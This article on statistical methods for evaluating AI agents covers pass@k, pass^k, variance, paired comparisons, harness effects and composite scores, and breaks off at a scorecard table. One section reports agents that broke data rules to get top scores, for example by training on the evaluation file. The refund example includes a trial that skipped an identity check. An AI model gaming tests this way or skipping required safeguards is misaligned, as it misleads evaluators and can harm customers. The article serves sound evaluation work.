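To estimate either measure, a tester runs m trials of a task, counts the successes, c, and imagines picking k of the m trials at random. Let C(m, k) stand for the number of different groups of k trials that one can pick from m. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(m − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates are therefore:

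pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the figure for each task and averages the results. Each task needs at least k trials.

In the refund task, m is 5 and c is 4. With k = 3, there are ten possible groups of three trials. Trial 3 failed, so only four groups consist entirely of successes: 1-2-4, 1-2-5, 1-4-5 and 2-4-5. No group consists entirely of failures, because there was only one failure. This gives:

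pass^3 = 4 / 10 = 0.40

pass@3 = 1 − 0 / 10 = 1

If the shop counts only successes that also followed its rules, trial 2 drops out and c falls to 3. Trials 1, 4 and 5 are then the only group of three in which every trial succeeds, so pass^3 falls to 0.10. Pass@3 is still 1, even though the agent would rarely serve three customers in a row properly.

It might seem simpler to cube the pass rate, which gives 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 instead of 0.40. The trouble is that the 80% is itself an estimate from five trials, and cubing it gives answers that are too high on average. Suppose that the agent's true success rate is 80%, so the correct value of pass^3 is 0.51. Five trials could then turn out as follows:

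| Successes in five trials | Chance of this result | Estimate from counting groups | Estimate from cubing the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.01 or less |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On average, counting groups gives the correct answer, while cubing gives one that is too high. Chen and colleagues show that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/m)^k, is also biased.

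An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. With only five trials, the pass^3 estimate for the agent in the table would be 1.00 about a third of the time and 0.10 about a fifth of the time. The pass@3 of 1 for the refund task is an equally rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still fail three times in a row about once in 125 cases.

### Why the average pass rate is not enough

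A second reason not to raise a benchmark's pass rate to the power of k, even when the tester knows the rate exactly, is that it is usually an average over easy and hard tasks. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, so its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation is correct when 75% is the agent's pass rate on a single task.

Suppose that a benchmark has two tasks, and that the agent always solves one of them and solves the other half the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is:

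(1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = (1 + 0.125) / 2 ≈ 56%

The shortcut underestimates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and the gap can grow with k. In this example, it gives 6% for ten trials, but the correct figure is 50% because the agent never fails the easier task. The shortcut also overestimates pass@k, giving a pass@3 of 98% instead of the correct 94%.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much an agent's chance of success can vary between tasks in a real benchmark. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. In a typical set of five trials, the agent solved about 16% of the tasks every time, solved 37% some of the time, and failed the other 47% every time.

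Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. It had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results varied on about 27% of the tasks.

The largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. (The paper's introduction describes this figure as the largest gap between best and worst case, but the gap between DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 is already 37.4 points.)

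A stable overall score can hide a lot of this variation. Podivilov and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, through the 32 cases of AgentLens five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But half of the cases passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others:

| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
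| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The score moved so little because lucky passes in one part of the benchmark mostly cancelled out unlucky failures in another. These counts give a pass rate of 72.5%, a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%. Pass^3 is 53%, whereas cubing the pass rate gives 38%.

Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model to bring out this variation, so a much stronger or weaker model would probably vary on fewer cases. The 15 cases that passed all five trials could still fail on later runs, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row.

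The 16 cases that varied are particularly useful to a developer because each has a successful and an unsuccessful transcript of the same task. The developer can look for where the two diverged, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with the Django task.

Some testers summarize these results as one ratio. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. A ratio of 1 means the agent always repeats its successes. The refund agent's ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5.

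The ratio is easy to misread because it rises with the pass rate. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a ratio of 0.5³ / 0.5 = 0.25, while one with a 90% chance has a ratio of 0.81. The ratio is therefore most informative when comparing agents with similar pass rates.

### Does the agent take the same path at the same cost?

Suppose two agents each have a 60% pass rate on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 60 and always fails the other 40. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task. The first agent is much easier to use, because its owner can find out which requests it can't handle and send those to a person. The second agent might fail on any customer's request.

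Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates these two agents. If p is the share of trials of a task that passed, then:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. The agent that always solves the same 60 tasks therefore scores 1, while the other agent scores about 0.04 with enough trials. On the refund task, the success rate is 0.8, which gives a score of 0.36. If only successes that followed the rules count, the success rate is 0.6 and the score falls to 0.04.

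With few trials, this measure makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that passes half the time should score 0, but it can't split five trials evenly, and its average score over many five-trial tests would be 0.2. An agent that fails every time also gets the highest possible score. If an agent goes from solving a task 10% of the time to 50%, its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. Testers should therefore always report outcome consistency beside the pass rate.

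Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent's path and its use of resources:

- **Types of action.** For each trial, the tester works out what share of the actions were searches, edits and so on. The score is 1 minus the average difference between these shares for every pair of trials. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with nothing in common.
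- **Order of actions.** For every pair of trials, the tester counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average.
- **Resources.** For cost, time and similar quantities, the tester divides the standard deviation across trials by the mean, then averages the results. If that average is v, the score is e^(−v), which is 1 when every trial uses the same amount and approaches 0 as the variation grows.

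In trials 1 and 5 of the refund task, the agent made the same six calls but read the policy at a different point in each. The pair therefore scores 1 for types of action. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, so the pair scores 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67 for order.

Trials 1 and 2 also score 0.67 for order, because the only difference is two missing calls, one of which was the identity check. The measure doesn't distinguish a harmless change of order from a serious breach of the rules, so a tester still needs the list of required calls to grade each trial.

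Rabanser and colleagues count only successful trials when scoring resource use, so that failures don't distort the result. The four successful refunds score about 0.8 on cost and time. Including trial 3, which was the slowest and most expensive, would lower the score to about two-thirds.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found to be sound. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

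Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on older ones. The models were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Token and computing use also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so a company that sets its budget from a single trial could be badly wrong.

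Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so it varies more between trials. The result may also be partly because a weak model can score high on outcome consistency by reliably failing the hard tasks.

The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and other harnesses might give different results. Temperature 0 may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. But Bjarnason and colleagues found no gain in consistency from it in their coding tests, so this effect may be small.

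Whether an agent should take the same steps every time depends on its use. A bank that has to audit its agent's decisions will want it to, while a researcher looking for new ideas may prefer an agent that tries different approaches.

### When is it fair to keep the best attempt?

Since trials differ, a user can run an agent several times and keep the best result, a policy known as best-of-k. Pass@k measures how well this works in the ideal case where, as Chen and colleagues explain, somebody who already knows the tests picks the best result.

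Without such a person, most of the benefit can disappear. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, choosing a program that passed the tests raised this to 77.5%, but choosing the program to which the model gave the highest probability raised it only to 44.5%.

The same caution applies to *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on long office tasks in business software. Taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial-credit score of four models by about 8 points, but an office would get that benefit only if it could tell which attempt was best. Even the strongest models fully completed fewer than 4% of the tasks on the first attempt.

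Best-of-k also requires that failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can delete four bad patches and keep the fifth, but the shop can't process a refund three times and keep the best attempt, because each one may move money and send the customer another email. Pass^k is therefore the more relevant measure for the shop's agent.

A fair comparison gives each agent the same number of attempts, or at least the same budget, because five attempts cost about five times as much as one. The settings that suit best-of-k may also make single attempts worse. For a small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of the 100 has to work.

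Another danger is that the best-looking attempt may have broken the rules, as the flight-delay experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show. In the largest part of their study, they combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 trials. They scored each improved prediction program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

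Ten of the 312 trials broke the rules about data. In five, the agent added the evaluation file to the training data, though it was supposed to use that file only to check its work. In the other five, the program calculated statistics from the batch of flights it was predicting, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The seven highest scores came from these ten trials. The best of them was 0.8293, while the best score within the rules was 0.7695.

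None of these programs was trained on the hidden flights. Those trained on the evaluation file may really have been better at predicting delays, because they had extra training data from the same year. But they did not solve the task as set, and you could not tell that from the score alone.

The more attempts a user makes, the more likely this becomes. Those seven trials are only about 2% of the 312, but if somebody picked three trials at random and kept the highest score, it would come from one of the seven about 7% of the time. With ten trials, this would happen about 20% of the time.

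The solution is to reject any attempt that broke the rules, and only then compare scores. With this policy, and using the evaluation file to choose the winner, the median score rose from 0.7412 for one attempt to 0.7493 for three and 0.7548 for ten. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad one, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. Choosing with the hidden flights instead would have made almost no difference, so in this case the evaluation file gave the user a very good way to recognise the best program.

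Even so, the programs' advantage was partly specific to the test year. On flights from the following year, their improvement over the original program was only a third as large.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each finished program used the data and reading every suspicious case. They suggest preventing such violations where possible. If the agent can submit predictions for scoring but can't see the correct answers in the evaluation file, it can't train on them. A tester can also catch programs whose prediction for one flight depends on the other flights in the batch. The tester changes the other flights and checks whether the prediction changes.

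The shop would have the same problem if it chose one of its five trials as an example for training or documentation. If it picked the cheapest or fastest success, it would get trial 2, which skipped the identity check.

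## How many trials are enough to compare two agents?

Suppose the shop tries a rival agent on the same refund request, and the rival succeeds in all five trials, while the shop's own agent succeeded in four. This is weak evidence that the rival is better, because two agents that each succeed 80% of the time would get different scores from five trials about 68% of the time. Even a clear win would apply only to this request, and the rival might do worse on exchanges or cancelled orders.

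The shop therefore faces two kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be lucky or unlucky on a given task, and more trials of the task reduce this uncertainty. The shop may also have picked tasks that happen to suit one agent, and only more tasks can reduce that.

### Chance within a task and the choice of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same one for agents. Suppose a tester draws N tasks at random from all the tasks of interest and runs K trials of each. If p is the agent's true success rate on a task, then:

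variance of the average score = [variance of p across tasks + (average of p(1 − p)) / K] / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The measured score usually falls within two standard errors of the true score. The first term in the brackets comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and extra trials don't change it. The second term comes from chance. It is largest for tasks the agent passes half the time, and zero for tasks it always passes or always fails.

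Take a benchmark of 100 tasks. The agent always passes 40 of them, never passes another 40, and passes the other 20 half the time. The variance of p is then 0.20 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05, so the standard error is:

- one trial per task: √[(0.20 + 0.05) / 100] = 0.050, or 5.0 percentage points
- five trials per task: √[(0.20 + 0.01) / 100] ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

Running five times as many trials on the same tasks barely reduces the standard error, and even an unlimited number would only bring it down to 4.5 points. If the tester instead ran one trial on each of 500 tasks of the same kind, it would fall to 2.2 points.

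If the tester only wants to know the agent's score on these particular 100 tasks, the first term drops out, and five trials per task reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0. A developer checking whether an update improved the score on a fixed test set can use this smaller standard error. A shop that wants to predict how an agent will handle next month's requests needs the larger one, which includes the first term, and even that assumes the tasks are a fair sample of those requests.

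A common mistake is to treat all 500 trials as independent tasks. This gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 points, which is less than half the correct figure for new tasks and more than twice the correct figure for the fixed ones. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 trials of each of 20 tasks, the same mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3.

### More tasks or more trials?

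For a fixed total number of trials, using as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate. The variance due to the choice of tasks shrinks as the number of tasks grows, while the variance due to chance stays the same however the trials are divided. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 trials, in which differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as chance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would cut the 100-task standard error by nearly half.

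A tester still needs to repeat tasks to estimate pass^k, and to tell whether an agent failed because a task is hard or because it was unlucky. Good tasks can also take a long time to write (FrontierCode's took 40 hours each), and once a tester has used every available task, only more trials can improve precision.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in single-trial results that comes from differences between tasks:

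ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance from chance)

In the 100-task example, the ICC is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. Mustahsan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models with web search 64 trials of each GAIA question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from chance. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. Both models are old, but the results show that a single trial of a hard question can reveal little. Estimates of the ICC itself settled only after 8 to 16 trials per question on the more structured tasks, and after at least 32 on complex reasoning.

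The paper also argues that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. This seems too strict. Most buyers would prefer an agent that passes each task 90% of the time to one that always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. But the first agent has an ICC of 0, because the tasks don't differ in difficulty for it, while the second has an ICC of 1.

### Tasks that come in groups

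The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. For example, several coding tasks may come from the same project, and an agent that misunderstands the project may fail them all.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such benchmarks. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the tester multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it. The tester then adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by N², and adds the result to the ordinary variance.

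The correction can be large. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages.

Suppose the shop writes 20 refund requests and words each one in five ways, to get 100 tasks. If the agent always passes or fails all five wordings together, the shop has only 20 independent tasks. The correct standard error is then √5 (about 2.2) times the one calculated by treating all 100 tasks as independent.

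### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare their results on each task before averaging. Both agents will usually pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so those tasks don't show which agent is better. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes the variation caused by task difficulty.

For example, suppose that agent A passes 50 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 58, with one trial each. A tester who sees only these totals gets a standard error of 7.0 points for the difference, so the 8-point lead could easily be luck. The individual results may be more informative:

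| | Agents disagree on 12 tasks | Agents disagree on 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 2 | 16 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 24 |
| B's lead | 8 points | 8 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the agents are equally good | 4% | 27% |

The last row uses McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. Two equally good agents should each pass about half of those tasks, so a 10–2 split is fairly good evidence for B, but a 24–16 split is not.

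Miller calls this improvement "free", since it requires no extra trials. In the paper's example, where success rates on each question have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, pairing removes half of the variance. (The paper says a third, but this is a slip in the arithmetic, because 1/6 − 1/12 is 1/12 and not 1/9.)

Pairing works only if both agents get the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one system would have worked on the original code and the other on a transformed copy, so the pairing was invalid even though the tasks had the same labels.

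Pairing also doesn't remove chance. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks. The leader scored 0.300 higher on one task, which added 0.060 to the average difference, more than the lead itself. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the difference on that task disappeared and the lead fell to 0.0035.

### How many runs does a given difference need?

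A tester can estimate the number of runs in advance by making two choices. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, a rule of thumb is:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

The variance is that of an agent's score across identical runs. The 16 comes from the normal distribution, where the two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The square of their sum is 7.84, and doubling that to account for chance in both agents' scores gives about 16.

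In the 60,000 coding trials by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the number of runs for each agent is:

- to detect a 2-point gain: 16 × 1.5² / 2² = 9
- to detect a 1-point gain: 16 × 1.5² / 1² = 36

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of trials you need. With 500 tasks, running each of two agents 36 times takes 36,000 trials. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs at the smallest spread in scores they observed and 51 at the largest.

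These numbers apply only to the same fixed tasks, because variation between runs doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. Miller gives a formula for detecting a difference that should hold on new tasks too. If each agent's success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents, the smallest difference that 500 tasks can reliably detect is about 3.6 points, even with unlimited trials. Thirty-six runs might therefore show that one agent is a point better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is better at fixing software in general.

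More trials do help when there are few of them to begin with. For 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one trial per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Correcting the same slip gives 12.9 and 6.8.)

For a single task such as the refund, the variance of one trial is p(1 − p). To distinguish an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, the average variance is 0.125 and the shop needs:

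16 × 0.125 / 0.1² = 200 trials of each agent

At $0.09 per trial, that is $18 per agent. To distinguish 80% from 40%, 20 trials of each would be enough.

### One job, fifty-two times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran 312 flight-delay trials that show how misleading a smaller test can be. They tested six pairings of PI, OpenCode or Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash or DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and gave each pairing the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They used one task, so each run was a single trial.

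With rule-breaking trials excluded, the average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between trials of a single pairing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated what a tester with three trials of each pairing would have concluded. When two harnesses used the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

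They later gave the same three harnesses 52 trials each with a larger model, GLM-5.3. The rule of thumb gives these numbers of trials for the differences they observed:

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Trials needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, across the three harnesses | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
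| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The harness figures are probably too low. They use the widest gap for each model, chosen after the results were known, and chance tends to exaggerate such gaps. Harnesses with smaller gaps between them would need more trials.

GLM-5.3's advantage over the smaller Flash model was a larger effect, at about seven standard errors, and the study could detect it clearly. Even so, a tester who tried each model once would have picked the smaller one 28% of the time.

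The advantage also varied by harness, from 0.0152 in PI to 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. OpenCode had the highest average with GLM-5.3 Flash, but PI had the highest with DeepSeek. This study can't show which harness is better at other tasks, because all 468 trials used the same one.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han used many tasks and fewer repeats. They compared the effect of switching harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) with the effect of rerunning a model in the same harness. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which annotators estimated would take a person at least an hour each. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three. Four of the models also attempted the 447 easier tasks that worked without web access.

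For each pair of runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. For the five models with the most reruns, they also compared which files the agent had edited, with 1 meaning identical sets of files:

| What changed between the two runs | Hard tasks with a different result (median) | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
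| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Here, only changing the model altered noticeably more results than a rerun did, but the share of changed results can miss differences in quality between harnesses. If one harness passes a task half the time, the two will disagree on it half the time on average, whether the other always passes it, never passes it or also passes it half the time.

The pass rates are better evidence, and they mostly agree. On the hard tasks, each harness had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the highest with the remaining model. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and chance could explain every gap. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

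The real exceptions were two pairings with OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks, probably because of a limit on response length. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code told the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 of the 34 trials in which the response ended at the limit. With a higher limit, it passed 99 of 146 trials on the affected tasks, up from 86, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

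With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and then 20. On the easier tasks, the two agents were less than 2 points apart.

DeepSeek's results on the easier tasks also show how a significance test can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). With the two runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. A tester who had only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

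The 45 hard tasks are too few to detect small differences between harnesses for a single model. Two runs typically disagreed on about six of them. If two harnesses were equally good, one would win all six about 3% of the time, so a 6–0 split would be barely significant and a 5–1 split would not be significant. With the 445 easier tasks that could be scored, Liu and Han estimate that a single run of each harness has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

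### When more tasks don't help

A company buying a finished agent can compare each model and harness as a pair. For a tester ranking the models themselves, the choice of harness adds a third kind of uncertainty.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks to estimate reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 when ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 when ranking models.

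More tasks can't close this gap if every task uses the same few harnesses. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches:

V_model / (V_model + V_pairing / number of harnesses)

V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and V_pairing is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better. If the two are equal, the ceiling on reliability is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.80 with four. On the study's benchmarks, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

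Hardy and colleagues also project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. A well-planned mix could cut the cost of a test by up to 83%. These projections from a statistical model are rough because the nine benchmarks used only two or three harnesses each.

### Are repeated trials too expensive?

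Few teams can run a 500-task benchmark 36 times, but many comparisons don't need that many runs. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to a new agent often have large effects. Suppose a new prompt fixes 12 of 30 tasks and breaks none. If the change made no real difference, a split as uneven as 12–0 would happen in only about one in 2,000 comparisons. As the agent improves, further gains get smaller and take more tasks to detect.

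Jarmak advises testers to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would change their decision. If they would switch agents only for a 10-point improvement, they don't need a test that can detect a one-point difference. If a test finds no difference, they should report the smallest difference it could have detected, because a weak test can miss a real difference.

A tester with a fixed set of tasks can also save money by repeating only the tasks whose results vary. In the 100-task example, 80 tasks always give the same result. Running those once and the other 20 five times takes 180 trials. The standard error on the full set of 100 tasks is then 1.0 point, the same as if every task were run five times, which would take 500 trials.

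Results often vary more between trials on some tasks than on others. In the time-limited scientific tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues, the share of configurations that finished only some of their trials ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks. The tester has to find out which tasks vary, and they may not be the same for both agents.

Earlier runs of both agents can show which tasks need extra trials, but they may miss some, since an agent that passes a task half the time will still give the same result three times in a row a quarter of the time. The tester should average the trials of each task before averaging across tasks, so that tasks with more trials don't count more. Repeating only the failures would be unfair, because the score could then only go up.

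### Trials that fail together

All of these calculations assume that trial results are related only through the difficulty of the task. A shared fault breaks this assumption. If the shop runs 50 trials during an hour when the payment service is down, it will get 50 failures from one cause. Leftover data from an earlier trial, a rate limit, or a faulty connection like the one that spoiled Kimi K2.6's tool calls can have the same effect.

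If any two trials in a batch of K have a correlation of r, the batch is only worth this many independent trials:

K / [1 + (K − 1) × r]

With 50 trials and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 4.6. More trials in the same batch would never bring it above 5.

A shared fault is especially misleading if it affects only one agent. If the shop tests its own agent on Monday and the rival on Tuesday, a slow payment service on Tuesday will look like a weakness of the rival. The shop can reduce this risk by alternating the agents and spreading the trials over several days. It should also log service failures so it can recognise trials that failed for the same reason.

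Providers can also change a model or its servers without notice, and repeating trials on the same day won't reveal this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the larger GLM model a day after the smaller one, so such a change could have produced part of the difference. They think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. They found no drift between the first and second halves of the larger model's trials, and a small earlier test in which the two models' trials overlapped in time gave a similar advantage of 0.0075.

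## Should the separate scores be combined into one?

A shop choosing a support agent will probably pick only one, so it may want a single score for each candidate. Combining the scores does little harm if they all rank the candidates in much the same order. If the rankings often differ, a combined score can hide the differences the shop most needs to know about.

### Do the scores measure different things?

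AgentLens, the coding benchmark with simulated users, gives each system six scores out of 100. One is the pass rate on formal checks. The other five come from a model grader, which scores the end result, instruction-following, avoidable mistakes (a higher score means fewer), pleasantness and tool use. Podivilov and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of scores across 15 systems. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

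The judged scores were closely related. Nine of their ten correlations were above 0.8, and the highest, between pleasantness and avoidable mistakes, was 0.96. The tenth, between the end result and tool use, was 0.68. Formal checks correlated less strongly with the judged scores, from 0.40 for tool use to 0.69 for avoidable mistakes.

Podivilov and colleagues attribute this pattern to a shared quality factor, since a strong system tends to do most things better. The grading may also contribute. GPT-5.4 gave all five judged scores after reading the same transcripts, so a good general impression could have raised them all.

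The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 15 systems. A rough 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation is −0.14 to 0.76, and even that assumes the systems are independent, although several share a model or a harness.

Podivilov and colleagues then tried to remove the shared factor by dividing each score by the system's overall index, the plain average of all six scores. The correlation between the end result and tool use fell from 0.68 to −0.66, and the correlation between formal checks and pleasantness fell from 0.66 to −0.74. They concluded that the six scores carry largely different information.

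This is weak evidence, because the division itself tends to produce negative correlations. The six divided scores always add up to six, so when one is higher, the others must be lower in total. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, a study of a psychological test with the same property, gives the average correlation between k scores with a fixed total. If the scores vary equally, it is:

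−1 / (k − 1) = −1 / 5 = −0.2 for six scores

Podivilov and colleagues report 15 correlations after the division, with an average of −0.16, close to this figure. The average would be negative no matter what the six scores measured.

The formula doesn't settle the value for any particular pair. *A Bayesian method for detecting pairwise associations in compositional data* shows that unrelated quantities can end up with any correlation from −1 to 1 when a researcher converts them to shares of a total. But the −0.74 for formal checks and pleasantness has a simple explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 in Explyt's harness, the top-ranked system, scored 81.2 on formal checks and 92 on pleasantness, with an index of 81.5. Mimo V2.5 Pro, near the bottom, scored 62.5 and 36, with an index of 45.1. Dividing by the index gives:

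| System | Formal checks / index | Pleasantness / index |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Mimo V2.5 Pro | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Opus is better on both scores, but its divided score for formal checks is lower because pleasantness varies much more between systems than formal checks do. This would happen even if the two scores always rose together.

The correlation of −0.66 between the end result and tool use is harder to explain this way, so it may reflect a real difference between systems. But it is one of the two most extreme values among 15 pairs, and its rough 95% interval runs from −0.88 to −0.22.

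### Similar totals, different agents

Individual systems give a better reason to keep the scores apart:

| System | Index | Formal checks | End result | Instructions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Explyt's harness | 81.5 | 81.2 | 94 | 75 | 83 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Explyt's harness | 70.2 | 81.2 | 66 | 62 | 83 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 70.1 | 90.6 | 80 | 62 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Explyt's harness | 64.8 | 87.5 | 73 | 50 | 62 |
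| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Explyt's harness | 64.1 | 87.5 | 66 | 53 | 61 |

Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest formal pass rate of the 17 systems on the leaderboard. Compared with the top-ranked system, its pass rate was much higher but its tool score was 25 points lower. Its index was almost the same as that of Sonnet in Explyt's harness, because a better end result and more formal passes made up for worse tool use. A developer who saw only the two indexes, 70.2 and 70.1, would conclude that the harness made no difference.

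The two DeepSeek models tied for different reasons. In side-by-side reviews, Pro was significantly better at following instructions, such as waiting for approval between steps and leaving certain files alone. Flash ignored such limits more often but got more work done. It also generated text more than twice as fast, which helped because each task had a time limit. A company with strict review procedures would probably want Pro, and a programmer working alone might prefer Flash. The summed score shows only that the models tied, and the reviews were needed to explain why, although Podivilov and colleagues write that a simple sum exposes this trade-off.

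### The refund scorecard

The full scorecard for the five refund trials is:

| Trial | Refund recorded | Identity verified first | Told the truth | Successful calls | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
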